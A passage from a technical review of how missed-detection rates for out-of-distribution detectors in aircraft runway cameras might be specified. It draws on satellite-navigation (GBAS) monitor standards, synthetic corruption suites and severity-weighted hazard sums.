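A theorem in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows that the detector's scores alone cannot fill this gap. Suppose that a detector flags 5% of images in testing but 14.5% in service. Perhaps ordinary images have changed and no OOD images have arrived. Or perhaps ordinary images have not changed, but 10% of all images are now OOD, with scores distributed like the highest 5% of ordinary scores. Both explanations predict the same unlabelled scores. A developer who believes the first will raise the threshold until the detector flags 5% again. If the second is true, the old threshold missed none of the OOD images,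 and the new one misses 66% of them.

Careful labelling of every approach would solve this, but it would still provide little evidence about m for rare types. If the detector caught all of 150 fog events, the 95% upper limit for m in fog would be 2%. If a type occurred only once and the detector caught it, the limit would be 95%. There would be no evidence about m for a type that has not occurred.

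In the hazard sum, the unseen types contribute their frequency multiplied by an unknown m and an unknown chance of a dangerous error. If the assessor sets both unknowns to 1, the contribution in this example is 1.2 × 10⁻³ per landing, 12,000 times the limit of 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous failure. Reducing the estimate to 10⁻⁷ would take 10 million approaches in which only one type appeared exactly once. An assessor could instead measure m against an agreed list of faults, as satellite navigation does, and keep a separate allowance for everything else.

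## How satellite-navigation monitors specify missed detection

Aircraft that land by satellite navigation already depend on monitors with specified missed-detection probabilities. The permitted probability falls as the error caused by a fault grows, and the monitors have to meet the limit for every fault on an agreed list.

The landing aid is a ground-based augmentation system (GBAS). A satellite receiver calculates its position from its distances to several satellites, but satellite clock errors and atmospheric delays distort each measured distance. A GBAS station at the airport has receivers at surveyed points, so it can calculate the error in each distance and broadcast a correction. A nearby aircraft's measurements have almost the same errors, so the correction removes most of them. The station also monitors the satellite signals and must withdraw a satellite's correction if a fault makes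 that correction misleading. For GAST D, the GBAS service type for landings in low visibility, the station has 1.5 seconds to do this.

### A limit for each size of error

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets the limits in a standard that countries copy into their own rules, as in the Sierra Leone Civil Aviation Authority's *Part 10A- Aeronautical Telecommunications- Radio Navigational Aids* (2024). They apply to E, the error that a satellite fault leaves in one corrected distance, calculated for the runway threshold. ICAO's curve has three parts:

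| Error E in the corrected distance | Highest permitted missed-detection probability |
|---|---|
| Below 0.75 m | 1 (no detection required) |
| 0.75 m to 2.7 m | 10^(1.92 − 2.56 · E) |
| 2.7 m or more | 10⁻⁵ |

One of the listed faults makes the measured distance to a satellite accelerate suddenly. Murphy, Harris and colleagues, in *Fault Modeling for GBAS Airworthiness Assessments*, derive the resulting error. The correction takes about 2.5 seconds to reach the aircraft's position calculation. The station also broadcasts how fast the correction is changing, so the aircraft can extrapolate over the delay, but a straight-line extrapolation leaves out the acceleration. For an acceleration A and a delay t, the error settles at

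E = ½ · A · t · (t + 0.5)

With a delay of 2.5 seconds, the error E in metres is 3.75 times the acceleration A in m/s². An acceleration of 0.1 m/s² gives an error of 0.375 m, and the monitor may miss it every time. At 0.3 m/s², the error is 1.125 m and the monitor may miss 11% of such faults. At 1 m/s², the error is 3.75 m and the monitor may miss only one fault in 100,000.

Like an OOD detector, a GBAS monitor misses small faults more often than large ones. The curve permits this because small faults hardly affect the landing. Murphy and colleagues describe the landing rules behind the GAST D limits. The aircraft has to touch down inside a box that starts 200 feet beyond the runway threshold, ends 2,700 feet beyond it and stays 5 feet inside the runway's edges. When one condition is at its most critical value and the others vary normally, the chance of landing outside the box may be at most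 10⁻⁵. For a satellite fault, the requirement is in effect

m(E) · q(E) ≤ 10⁻⁵

where q(E) is the chance that an undetected error of size E leads to a landing outside the box. These are the factors m and q of the hazard sum, but here both depend on the size of the error. Below 0.75 m, q is low enough without any monitor. From 2.7 m upwards, the curve is as strict as it would be if every undetected error led to a bad landing.

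For errors above 1.6 m, a further rule requires the probability that the fault occurs, multiplied by the probability *m* that the monitor misses it, to be below 10⁻⁹ in any one landing. If the fault has a probability of 10⁻⁴ per landing, *m* must be below 10⁻⁵. This is stricter than the curve, which permits 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ at an error of 2 m. If the fault has a probability of 10⁻⁶, the rule only requires *m* to be below 10⁻³, so the curve is stricter at that error.

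In both rules, a miss means that the station failed to act on the fault within 1.5 seconds, so m covers a series of measurements, unlike a missed-detection rate for single camera images.

### Named faults and the search for the worst case

The Sierra Leone Civil Aviation Authority lists four satellite faults:

- **Signal deformation:** the satellite distorts the shape of its signal, so different receivers measure different distances.
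- **Code–carrier divergence:** a receiver measures distance both from a code in the signal and from the radio wave that carries it, and the two measurements drift apart.
- **Excessive acceleration:** the measured distance jumps or changes rapidly.
- **Wrong orbit data:** the satellite broadcasts a false position for itself.

Such a list becomes a threat model when each fault has physical parameters with agreed ranges. For signal deformation, the parameters are the timing error of the signal's transitions, the frequency of the ringing after each transition, and how fast the ringing dies away. A tester calculates E and m for each combination of values. The monitors fail the test if any combination is above the limit, so the tester does not need to know how common each combination is.

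*Closed-Form Study of Undetected Range Errors Induced by Ionospheric Anomalies* (2023) shows how such a search works for a threat that comes from the ionosphere rather than the satellites. The ionosphere, the electrically charged part of the upper atmosphere, delays satellite signals. GBAS corrections cancel this delay only if it is nearly the same at the aircraft and the station. During a disturbance, a steep front can pass between them. The model describes a front by its gradient (the change in delay per kilometre), width and speed.

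The study simulates an aircraft approaching at 70 metres a second towards a threshold 5 km from the station. The front either moves with the aircraft or comes from the opposite direction. For each combination of values, the simulation calculates the error at the threshold and runs three monitors. One tests for code–carrier divergence at the station, another tests for a gradient between the station's antennas, and a third, on the aircraft, compares distances smoothed over 30 and 100 seconds. The search records the largest error that none of the three detects.

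The divergence monitor illustrates how a designer builds a missed-detection probability into a monitor. Its noise has a standard deviation of 6.9 mm per second. The alarm threshold is 5.91 standard deviations, and a fault counts as detectable if it is a further 6.0 standard deviations above that. In the notation of the normal-score example, τ is 5.91 and d is 11.91, so

m = Φ(5.91 − 11.91) = Φ(−6) ≈ 10⁻⁹

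The smallest divergence that the monitor detects this reliably is 11.91 × 6.9, or about 82 mm per second. A front with a gradient of 500 mm per km that passes at 85 metres a second changes the delay by 42.5 mm per second. The ionosphere delays the code but advances the carrier by the same amount, so the two diverge at twice that rate, 85 mm per second. This matches the simulations, in which the monitor did not detect this front at speeds below 85 metres a second. The designers therefore know which fronts this monitor misses and can check whether the other two monitors detect them.

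The study uses the results to derive a bound on the largest undetected error, expressed as a linear function of the front's gradient and speed. A station's designer can use this bound instead of repeating the whole search.

### How often the faults occur

A worst-case search removes the need for weights within a fault type, but the rule for errors above 1.6 m still needs the probability of the fault itself. For satellites, this probability can come from the service record. *Determination of Fault Probabilities for ARAIM* (Walter, Blanch and colleagues, 2019) develops a method for a related system, in which the aircraft checks the satellites' signals against one another. The method counts a fault whenever the error in a satellite's signal, at the worst location on the ground, exceeds a stated multiple of the accuracy the satellite broadcasts, so any observer can determine whether a fault occurred.

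If k faults occur in T hours, they estimate the fault rate as

R = (k + ½) / T

The extra half keeps the estimate above zero when no fault has occurred. The satellites of the US Global Positioning System (GPS) had five individual faults in 11 years. With 30 satellites in service, those years amount to about 2.9 million satellite-hours, which gives a rate of 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Walter and colleagues more cautiously use the worst three-year period, which gives 5.7 × 10⁻⁶, and advise against any value below 10⁻⁵, the rate that the GPS operator commits to. A fault lasts about an hour before users receive a warning, so at 10⁻⁵ per hour the probability that a given satellite is faulty at any moment is also about 10⁻⁵.

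The formula assumes that faults are independent and that their rate is constant. Russia's GLONASS satellites do not fit these assumptions. They had two individual faults in 2015 but 31 in 2016, and some satellites failed again soon after a first fault. Walter and colleagues were therefore not confident enough to validate the fault rate in GLONASS's draft specification.

Faults that affect several satellites at once are harder to rule out, because each hour of operation counts as only one hour of evidence for the whole constellation, rather than one hour per satellite. GPS had no such faults in the 11 years. An assessor would need about six years without one to verify a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, or more than 17 years after adding one imaginary fault as a precaution, as Walter and colleagues recommend. For Europe's newer Galileo satellites, Alonso Alonso judges in *Galileo broadcast ephemeris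 and clock errors and observed fault probabilities for ARAIM* that a record of more than five years only "starts to become statistically significant".

Severe ionospheric events are rarer still and vary with the region and the solar cycle. With enough data, an assessor could treat them statistically and calculate

P(undetected error above the limit) = Σ p_i · m_i

where p_i is the probability of event i and m_i is the probability that the monitors miss it, added up over the events that push the error above the limit. A Monte Carlo simulation of GAST D landings took this approach with more than a billion events, whose parameters it drew at random from assumed distributions. The probability of an undetected error above 2.75 m, the highest that the standard permits for the ionosphere, was well below 10⁻⁹. This total depends on the assumed distributions, but the largest error in any simulated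 event was 2.74 m, so different weights for the same events would not have pushed it over the limit.

Murphy and colleagues do not assign a probability to ionospheric anomalies, because they consider the historical data too limited. They assume that an anomaly occurs and require the aircraft to land safely with the largest error that can remain, which is 2.75 m in the measured distance to one satellite. ICAO's standard also has a separate requirement for ionospheric anomalies, which it excludes from its limit of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per approach on the overall risk from a GAST D ground station.

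How risk is divided among causes is partly a convention. The *GBAS CAT III L1 Safety Assessment Report*, from a European air-traffic research programme, applies the limit of 10⁻⁹ per landing to each cause instead of to their sum, on the grounds that the causes are independent. But the probabilities of independent causes still add up, so ten causes at the limit would give a total of nearly 10⁻⁸. An assessor who copied this practice for a camera with dozens of shift types would need to justify the total.

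### Missed detection against a camera's position error

The most useful idea for camera perception is to state missed detection against the error in the output. For a runway camera, the output is the aircraft's calculated position, and the rate would be

m(e) = P( no alarm within the permitted time, given a position error of size e )

Haze would then need no alarm if the estimated position stayed correct. No one would have to decide whether a blurred runway is in-distribution, a question on which Zhang and colleagues disagree with Dario and colleagues. Position errors on ordinary images would also count. A developer could measure m(e) on test flights by comparing the position estimated from the camera images with a precise satellite position.

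Murphy and colleagues model a fault as an error that grows at a steady rate, which can be anything from almost zero to an instant jump. They argue that this model covers the listed satellite faults, including acceleration, when the aim is to test an aircraft's response. A similar test of a runway system could use position errors that drift slowly or jump. It would show how much error the aircraft can tolerate, whatever the cause, but not whether an image-based detector would notice the cause.

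A missed-detection rate stated for a given output error still depends on how the causes of that error are weighted, because different causes can produce the same error. Suppose that dense fog and a camera mounting turned by 1 degree can each put the calculated position 32 metres to one side at 1 nautical mile, and that a detector misses 1% of the fog images and 95% of those from the turned camera. The detector misses 10% of such errors if fog causes nine out of ten of them, and 86% if the turned mounting does.

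GBAS avoids this by applying the limit to each fault separately. Under the same rule, the camera's detector would fail on the turned mounting alone, however rare that fault was. The designer would then know that the system needs another monitor, such as a comparison with a second sensor. An average missed-detection rate of 10% could have hidden that need.

### What is missing for cameras

A GBAS tester can search for the worst case because a few numbers describe each threat. Nobody has agreed on such numbers for image faults. Fog's effect on an image depends on its density, but also on the light, the distance to the runway and the background scenery. Possenti and colleagues' toolkit of sensor faults has severity levels, but not in physical units. The set of OOD inputs is also unbounded, so any list would leave some out.

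The link between a fault and its effect is also much simpler in satellite navigation. Doubling the acceleration in the earlier example doubles the error in the distance. The position error is the distance error multiplied by a factor that depends only on where the satellites are in the sky. If the factor for height is 2, an error of 1.6 m in one distance causes a height error of 3.2 m. The aircraft's manufacturer sets the largest acceptable factor, and the aircraft rejects any arrangement of satellites with a larger one.

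A neural network has no such formula. Doubling the fog density might leave the runway box where it was or move it to a taxiway. A tester who finds small errors at two densities cannot assume that errors at the densities in between are also small.

Some camera faults fit the GBAS pattern more closely. A rotated mounting, a wrong focal length and a delay each have a measurable size, and geometry gives the approximate position error. A developer could agree on ranges for these faults, search them for the worst case and set a limit on m for each size of error. But most of these faults are not visible in a single image, so the method would be better suited to a monitor that compares sensors than to an OOD detector.

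The third gap is the lack of a service record. Thirty GPS satellites provide about 263,000 satellite-hours of evidence a year, and receivers around the world observe the same signals. Airlines could collect comparable data for runway cameras. By Walter and colleagues' formula, 50,000 approaches without a given fault would support a rate of 10⁻⁵ per approach. With the imaginary extra fault included, the same rate would require 150,000 approaches. But the airlines would first have to agree on what counts as a fault. If they defined it by the size of the position error, retraining the network could change the fault rate even if the weather and the cameras stayed the same, and the earlier record might no longer apply.

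### Threat models after new events

Even satellite navigation's threat models have needed revision. Most satellite errors affect the ground station and the aircraft almost equally, so the ground station's correction cancels them. But in 1993 the GPS satellite SVN 19 transmitted a distorted signal that different receivers tracked differently, which left position errors of several metres after correction. Engineers then developed models of distorted signals, and ICAO included one in its standards.

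The ionospheric model has also expanded to include plasma bubbles, which are regions with few charged particles. An earlier formula for the largest undetected error, for a GBAS service type with less demanding landings, covered only the fronts that occur at middle latitudes. Nearer the equator, including in Brazil and the Asia-Pacific region, a bubble can drift across the signals' path, and the delay falls on one side of it and rises again on the other. *Closed-Form Study of Undetected Range Errors Induced by Ionospheric Anomalies* therefore adds a second shape to the search, with two gradients, two sloping edges and a gap between them. ICAO (2021) proposed further changes to its standard to support protection against ionospheric gradients. A station tested only against fronts could meet every limit in its threat model and still have no demonstrated limit on the error from a plasma bubble.

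## What a synthetic corruption suite measures

Runway cameras have no agreed list of faults like the one for satellite navigation. The nearest substitute is a corruption suite, a fixed set of artificial degradations that a tester applies to ordinary test images at several strengths. A short program can add fog, blur or noise to thousands of images, so the tester can measure a missed-detection rate for each condition with very little effort. It is less clear whether those rates also hold for real fog or a real dirty lens.

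### How engineers build a suite

Most suites follow ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. The steps are simple:

1. Take test images with known correct answers.
2. Choose the corruptions. The standard list has 15: three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog, brightness, contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression.
3. Set several levels for each corruption, usually five, by changing a parameter such as the width of the blur.
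4. Apply every corruption at every level to every image and keep the original answers, since a blurred runway is still in the same place.
5. Run the network and the detector on all the versions.

In aviation, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), which outside contractors wrote for the agency, asks developers to check that a model's performance stays stable on corrupted or naturally noisy data.

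The levels have no common unit. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured how much each standard corruption changes a set of everyday photographs. One of their measures, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, falls by 10 decibels when the mean squared error of the pixels grows tenfold. At level 3 it is 22.2 decibels for defocus blur and 12.3 for fog, so fog changes the pixels far more. But blur scores higher on a learned measure of visible difference, at 0.43 compared with 0.31 for fog.

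Higher levels are not always stronger either. Frosted blur at level 2 is slightly weaker than at level 1 on two of the three measures that Becker and colleagues used. They also found two programs that offer "Gaussian blur" at levels 1 to 5 but with different strengths. A missed-detection rate for "level 3 blur" therefore has little meaning unless the tester also names the program.

A suite can instead define its severity levels in physical units. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tests networks that detect missing people in drone images. It defines its three low-light levels as exposure losses of 1.6, 2.9 and 4.5 stops, where each stop lost halves the light. A user can compare these levels with real conditions, but physical units do not make different corruptions equally hard. At the strongest level, smoke and dust reduce the contrast to nearly the same value, yet one network detected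 39% of the people in smoke and only 6% in dust.

### Fifteen miss rates for one runway detector

Dario and colleagues built a corruption suite from 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the network's training data. They applied brightness, defocus blur, fog, frosted blur and Gaussian noise at three levels each, which gave 33,180 corrupted images. The recorded position of the aircraft stayed the same, so only a monitor that uses the image could detect the corruptions.

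They count the network as wrong on an image if it misses the runway or draws a box in the wrong place. A box is right only if the area it shares with the true box is at least 70% of the area that the two boxes cover together. Three measures then describe a monitor, each as a share of all images:

- Safety gain is the share on which the network is wrong and the monitor rejects the image.
- Residual hazard is the share on which the network is wrong and the monitor accepts the image.
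- Availability cost is the share on which the network is right but the monitor rejects the image.

For fog at level 2, the detector based on brightness, saturation, entropy and edges has these results:

| | Network wrong | Network right |
|---|---|---|
| Detector flags the image | 19.9% (safety gain) | 58.7% (availability cost) |
| Detector accepts the image | 6.2% (residual hazard) | 15.2% |

Three quarters of the alarms stopped images that the network would have handled correctly. Since every corrupted image counts as OOD in this experiment, the missed-detection rate is the sum of the bottom row, or

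m = 1 − (safety gain + availability cost)

which is 21.4% here. Dario and colleagues do not list missed-detection rates. Those in the next table are calculated from their published safety gains and availability costs. The last three columns give the share of images on which the network is wrong, which is 20% without any corruption.

| Corruption | m, level 1 | m, level 2 | m, level 3 | Network wrong, level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
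|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 19.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 28% | 45% | 61% |
| Defocus blur | 66.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 25% | 42% | 62% |
| Fog | 60.0% | 21.4% | 5.3% | 24% | 26% | 29% |
| Frosted blur | 80.4% | 80.6% | 28.3% | 27% | 39% | 41% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 32% | 60% | 82% |

The rates run from 0% to 81%, and their plain average is 24%.

All of them come with a high false alarm rate of 19.1%, the share of uncorrupted test images that the detector flags. If each of the four properties had a 1% cutoff at both ends of its range, the detector would flag at most 8% of the training images. The new runways therefore probably look somewhat different from those in the training set, even without added fog.

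The normal-score model gives a rough estimate of the miss rate at a stricter threshold, although this detector's output is not a single, normally distributed score. A detector that misses 21.4% of images at a 19.1% false alarm rate has a d of about 1.7. At a 0.1% false alarm rate, it would miss about 92%.

### Why frosted blur gets through

At levels 1 and 2 of frosted blur, the detector flags 19.6% and 19.4% of the images, almost the same share as without corruption. It barely responds to the blur, and would probably have flagged most of those images anyway. The network does get worse, and at level 2 it makes errors on 39% of the images. The detector accepts 85% of the images with errors, which leaves a residual hazard of 33%, the highest in the suite.

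The four image properties probably explain this. Frosted blur imitates frosted glass by moving pixels to nearby positions. This hardly changes the average brightness or saturation, and the jagged outlines it creates may make up for the edges it removes. Defocus blur only smooths the image, which reduces the amount of edges, and the detector catches every image at level 2.

Light fog is also hard to detect but does less damage. At level 1, the detector misses 60% of the foggy images, while the network's error share rises only from 20% to 24%. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) reports a similar pattern for artificial fog in street scenes. Light fog was hard to detect and barely affected the networks, and detection improved as the fog did more harm. Frosted blur at level 2 does not follow this pattern, so it isn't safe to assume that most misses are harmless.

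Dario and colleagues also tested a second monitor, which checks the network's internal values. At level 2 of frosted blur, adding it reduces the share of images missed from 81% to 67%. But the two monitors together also flag 27% of uncorrupted images, compared with 33% of blurred ones, so much of the improvement comes from extra alarms unrelated to the blur.

### What the average of 24% hides

An average over the suite gives each cell the same weight, although nobody chose the cells to match how often the conditions occur. Like any mixture of rates, it can take any value between the lowest and the highest, here 0% and 81%. Even modest changes to the suite move it a long way:

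| Cells in the average | Average m |
|---|---|
| All 15 | 24% |
| Level 1 only | 45% |
| Level 3 only | 7% |
| All except frosted blur | 14% |
| Frosted blur only | 63% |

A tester could also lower the average by adding the other two kinds of noise from the standard list. If the detector caught them as often as it catches Gaussian noise, the average would fall to 17% without any change to the detector.

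Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, show what a properly weighted result requires. They tested a runway-detection network in a simulator and varied the glide slope angle and the distance to the runway. Let x be a combination of the two, f(x) be 1 if the network fails there and 0 if it does not, and p(x) be the probability of meeting x on an approach. The failure probability is then

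P(failure) = Σ f(x) · p(x)

Simulator runs are slow, so the method concentrates on informative combinations, such as those near the boundary between success and failure. It draws them from a different distribution, q(x), and corrects for this by weighting each result by p(x)/q(x). It also fits a statistical model to the results to predict failures at combinations that the simulator has not run.

The same sum would give a meaningful average of the 15 miss rates if p(x) were known. Flight records could provide p(x) for angles and distances. No such record exists for frosted blur at level 2, because that level does not correspond to any measured state of a lens or windscreen.

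### How much 79 runways can prove

In five of the 15 cells, the detector's missed-detection rate was zero to the three decimals that Dario and colleagues report. When a tester finds no misses in n independent cases, the 95% upper limit for m is about 3/n, which is 0.14% for 2,212 independent images.

But the images are not independent, because they show 79 runways, with an average of 28 images each. Dario and colleagues consider images of the same runway so similar that they kept them together when they split their training data. If each runway counts as one case, the upper limit is 3/79, or 3.8%.

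The truth lies somewhere between the two limits. A standard correction from survey statistics gives the effective number of cases as

n_eff = n / (1 + (b − 1) · ρ)

where b is the number of images per runway and ρ is the correlation between misses on the same runway. A ρ of 0 gives 2,212 cases and a ρ of 1 gives 79. With a ρ of 0.5, there are about 153 effective cases, and the upper limit is 2%. A cell without any misses contains no information about ρ, so a cautious assessor would use 3.8%.

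Combining the cells does not help, because all 33,180 images show the same 79 runways. On the cautious assumption, the 30,000 independent cases needed in the earlier landing example would have to come from 30,000 different runways, not from more corruptions or images of the same ones.

High miss rates are uncertain too. With 79 independent cases, the 81% miss rate for frosted blur has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way. The tiny difference between levels 1 and 2 could therefore easily be chance, but the difference between frosted blur and noise is far too large to be explained that way.

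### From artificial to real degradation

These limits concern artificial fog on synthetic runways. For an assessment, the rate also has to hold for real fog, and there is a physical reason to doubt it. In real fog, light from the scene fades with distance while scattered light takes its place. A common model of this is

I = J · t + A · (1 − t)

where I is the image, J the clear scene, A the colour of the fog and t the share of light that gets through. If t is 25% for a runway 3 nautical miles away, it is 79% for one at half a mile in the same fog. The standard fog corruption blends a cloudy texture into the finished image without using distance, so it can hide a near runway as much as a far one.

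However, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) concludes that artificial corruptions are generally a reasonable substitute for real ones. The study tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene, and compared each network's average performance on the 15 standard corruptions with its performance on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. The correlation was 0.76.

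The results for single conditions varied much more:

| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation across networks |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. The poor match between brightness and night is less surprising, since the standard brightness corruption makes images lighter. A high correlation shows only that the networks rank in roughly the same order under artificial and real conditions. The correlation for snow could still be 0.87 if every network did far worse in real snow than in artificial snow, so it doesn't support applying a miss rate measured on artificial snow to real snow.

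*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found no artificial corruption that correlated strongly with all the natural shifts it examined. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) showed that some selections of corruptions predict robustness to natural shifts much better than others.

Severe failures on synthetic corruptions may carry over to real images more reliably. Vinaykumar and Kamasani found that all three of their networks detected nobody at the strongest artificial low-light level. On 300 real night images from drones, only 2 of 759 people were found. Training the networks on milder artificial darkness raised the share of people found at the strongest artificial level by 6 to 19 percentage points, but this improvement did not extend to the real night images, so the suite was a poor guide to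 whether the remedy worked.

The most direct evidence on OOD detectors comes from *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025). Like Bhuyan, they flagged images whose encoder features had a low likelihood, in this case under a model of ordinary street scenes. Their FPR95 is the missed-detection rate at a 5% false alarm rate. The table shows the five encoders that did best on artificial rain. DINO is the predecessor of DINOv2, and Grounding DINO is a network that finds objects that match a text description.

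| Encoder | Artificial rain missed | Real rain missed |
|---|---|---|
| DINO (ViT-B/8) | 0% | 58% |
| Grounding DINO (SwinB) | 0% | 35% |
| Grounding DINO (SwinT) | 0% | 34% |
| DINO (ViT-B/16) | 3% | 68% |
| CLIP (RN50x64) | 4% | 22% |

All eight encoders in this comparison missed more real rain than artificial rain. The CLIP version ranked first on real rain but fifth on artificial rain, so a developer who relied on the artificial images would have chosen a worse detector for real rain.

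Part of the gap arises because the artificial rain includes drops on the lens, whereas the real photographs show rain only in the surroundings. Keser and colleagues also added clear-weather images from the real dataset to the training data for the test on real rain, so the two conditions differ in more than the rain. The direction of the error also varies. The same CLIP version missed 67% of images with light artificial fog but only 3% of those with real snow, so an assessor cannot simply assume that a suite's rates are too low and add a margin.

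Training on artificial fog has also had disappointing results. In *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), networks trained only on artificial fog did slightly worse in real fog than one trained only on clear-weather data. *FogDrive* (2026), which presents a simulated driving dataset with three fog densities, recommends checking any result on real measurements before applying it to real fog.

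### Photographs of pictures as a middle course

Some researchers photograph pictures under controlled lighting, so the test includes a real camera and the correct answers are still known. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, displayed images on a screen in a dark room and took 202,000 photographs with different lighting and camera settings. Training a network on images with heavy artificial alterations raised its accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4% but lowered its accuracy on these photographs from 50.4% to 49.1%.

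Results from this method also depend on how the researchers take the photographs. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) reprinted 20 source images from a later benchmark of this kind, which uses printed pictures, and photographed them with four combinations of print size and zoom. With automatic exposure, average accuracy was 28% on the published photographs but between 54% and 88% on the new ones. A method for choosing the exposure gave accuracy 21 percentage points higher than automatic exposure on the published photographs, but slightly lower in all four new set-ups. The sample was small and the lighting was not identical, but with differences this large, it is risky to treat a result from one studio as a property of the network.

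For runways, real images offer a more direct check. Dario and colleagues left out the real footage in their test set because they had trained the network only on synthetic images. According to *LARD 2.0* (2026), which describes the successor to their dataset, the first version also contained a hand-picked set of unusual real images and videos. Such a set is too selective to estimate the missed-detection rate in service, but it could show whether the detector reacts to real haze as it does to artificial fog. In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) combine simulator images with a few real ones and treat the difference between the two as something developers have to reduce.

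### Using a suite in an assessment

A suite can support a miss rate for one condition if the tester states the corruption program, the level, the false alarm rate and the number of independent runways. For example, another laboratory can check the claim "No misses in artificial defocus blur at level 2, on 79 runways, at a 19% false alarm rate". To extend that claim to a real out-of-focus lens, the tester needs images taken through such a lens.

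The tester also has to keep the suite separate from the detector's development. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026), the test corruptions are not identical to those in training, so the results reflect more than recognition of familiar effects. The separation matters more for some corruptions than for others. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts how an object-detection network will perform on degraded images. Leaving Gaussian noise out of the monitor's training raised its prediction error on noisy images from 0.047 to 0.053, while leaving out frosted blur raised its error on blurred images from 0.040 to 0.094.

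Suites are useful for comparing detectors because each detector sees the same images. The monitor of internal values that Dario and colleagues tested misses between 70% and 87% of the images in every cell. At the strongest noise level, where the network is wrong on 82% of images, the monitor misses 87% and the image-based detector misses 0%. The monitor also raises fewer false alarms, 11% compared with 19%, so a fair comparison would first set both to the same false alarm rate. But that difference cannot explain the gap in missed detections. The image-based detector is better on noise within the suite, though the results for rain show that a ranking can change on real images.

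A suite also works well as a regression test, which checks whether a software change has made anything worse. Krumpl and colleagues found with ReAct that retraining a network can ruin a detector that depends on it, and rerunning the suite would reveal a large loss within hours. The images must be the same in every run, so Vinaykumar and Kamasani derive every random choice from the image's name, the corruption, the level and a fixed number. They also set each network's threshold on clean images and keep it fixed, since a crew could not adjust it for every change in the weather.

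Finally, a suite gives a lower bound on the worst case. If the detector has to catch frosted blur at level 2, its worst-case m is at least about 70%, even after allowing generously for the sample of only 79 runways. Good results in the other 14 cells do not lower this bound. Agnihotri and colleagues found that a network's worst result across the corruptions predicted its performance in real bad weather slightly better than its average did, which is another reason to report the worst cell.

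Adding test conditions can raise the bound but cannot lower it. Becker and colleagues found that real camera and system failures include sudden breakdowns that the standard corruptions represent poorly, and Possenti and colleagues' fault toolkit adds frozen and delayed images. A single-image detector cannot tell a frozen image from an ordinary one, so including frozen images would raise the bound to about 81% at Dario and colleagues' setting and to 99.9% at one false alarm per 1,000 images.

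## Weighting missed detections by hazard severity

The average missed-detection rate over a corruption suite gives every miss equal weight, although many misses do no harm. If the detector accepts a slightly foggy image and the network still finds the runway, the aircraft gets a correct position. An assessor who wants a single figure could therefore count only harmful misses and weight them by severity. But the result depends on how often each condition occurs, which nobody knows for runway cameras. A single total also lets fewer minor harms offset more severe ones, which aviation rules do not allow.

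### The severity-weighted sum

The proposal adds a severity factor, s_k, to the hazard sum:

R = Σ s_k · λ_k · m_k · q_k

| Factor | Meaning | Where it would come from |
|---|---|---|
| s_k | How grave the harm is when a missed input of type k causes a hazardous output | The aircraft's hazard assessment |
| λ_k | How often type k occurs | Weather, maintenance and flight records |
| m_k | The share of type k that the detector misses | Tests on inputs of type k |
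| q_k | The chance that a missed input causes a hazardous output | Tests of the network on missed inputs, and simulation of the aircraft's response |

Ferreira and colleagues describe a method that similarly splits the risk of automated driving into exposure, severity and controllability. It expresses the risk as an expected number of injuries, which an assessor can compare with crash statistics. Exposure corresponds to λ, and controllability, the chance that someone can still prevent the harm, is part of q.

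In the runway tests of Dario and colleagues, m is about 80% at both levels 1 and 2 of frosted blur, but q, the share of missed images on which the network is wrong, rises from 27% at level 1 to 41% at level 2. The residual hazard, which here equals m · q, therefore rises from 22% to 33%.

These figures do not yet include severity, since a slightly loose box counts as much as a box around a taxiway.

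### Judging monitors by the model's errors

The argument for ignoring harmless misses comes largely from *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022). Some earlier papers had already tested how well detectors catch a model's errors. Guérin and colleagues named this task out-of-model-scope detection and argued that it is the real purpose of a monitor and that OOD detection is only a proxy for it.

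They tested how good a stand-in it is by simulating a perfect OOD detector, which used the labels to flag every OOD image and nothing else. They paired each of three sets of ordinary images with nine OOD sets, giving 27 OOD datasets, and used two network designs. A third of the OOD sets contained new classes, a third contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and a third contained adversarial images.

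Even for new classes, this detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases, and it missed a larger share for the other two kinds of shift. All the errors it missed were on ordinary images, which an OOD detector is supposed to accept.

The figure of 7% depends on the mix of images in the tests. Suppose 1% of a runway camera's images are OOD and the network is wrong on all of them. If it is also wrong on 20% of the ordinary images, a perfect OOD detector would leave 95% of the errors undetected. R also leaves out errors on ordinary images, because it covers only OOD inputs.

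Networks also classify many OOD images correctly. When Guérin and colleagues doubled the brightness of CIFAR-10 images, one network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. A detector that missed all the brightened images would have a missed-detection rate m of 100%, but four fifths of those misses would be harmless.

The choice of task also changes which detector looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six detectors on the 54 combinations of dataset and network. One of them, Outside-the-Box, caught the largest share of the network's errors but did not have the same lead at catching OOD images.

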